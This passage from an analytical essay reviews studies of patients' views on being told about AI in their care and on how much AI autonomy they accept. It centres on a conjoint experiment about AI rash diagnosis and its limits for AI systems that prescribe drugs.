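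Opinions vary more in smaller studies. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 of 42 participants said it was important or very important to be involved in deciding whether AI is used in their care. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, some patients regarded AI as the doctor's tool and saw no need to hear about it, while others wanted to know whether it had influenced the doctor's opinion. The focus groups in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care* were similarly divided, and one participant asked where disclosure should begin.

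Disclosure may also put patients off less than clinics fear. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* found no large fall in satisfaction when patients learned that AI had helped write a message. Participants preferred the shortest disclosure statement. But a prescription matters much more than a message, and a short statement may not be enough for a system that chooses drugs.

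The most detailed evidence on how much AI autonomy people accept comes from an experiment by Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of possible visits with randomly varied features and chose one from each pair. All the visits used AI and cost the same.

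| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in the chance of choosing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 points |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 points |
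| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 points |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 points |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No such certification | 11.1 points |
| Local hospital certification | No such certification | 7.8 points |

The 18.4 points mean that people chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without one, so a clinician's presence was important but not decisive. Raising the AI from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist added 13.4 points, less than a clinician's presence did. On these figures, a clinic that removed clinicians because its AI had improved by that much would make visits less attractive on average.

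The experiment doesn't show how many people would accept AI without a clinician, because participants had to choose one of two AI visits. It also concerned the diagnosis of a rash, and patients have less chance to question a wrong dose that takes effect overnight than a wrong diagnosis. None of these studies measured views on whether software should be allowed to start or switch a drug before a clinician has seen the order.

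The researchers also told participants how well the AI performed. Real patients rarely have such figures, and an adaptive system's performance may have changed since it was last measured. The researchers did not describe how carefully the clinician would check the AI's work. Participants who chose the visit with a clinician may have assumed a proper review, but the description would also have fitted a clinician who accepted every recommendation.

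People may also act differently from their survey answers when they are ill, short of money or unable to get an appointment. Attitudes can change as AI becomes more familiar, and Cohen points out that disclosure rules influence how familiar it becomes. The legal standard also depends on what a reasonable patient would consider significant, which is partly a moral judgement that a survey can't settle. If 63% want to be notified, that is a good reason to notify patients, but it doesn't mean the other 37% have agreed to be treated by software without being told.
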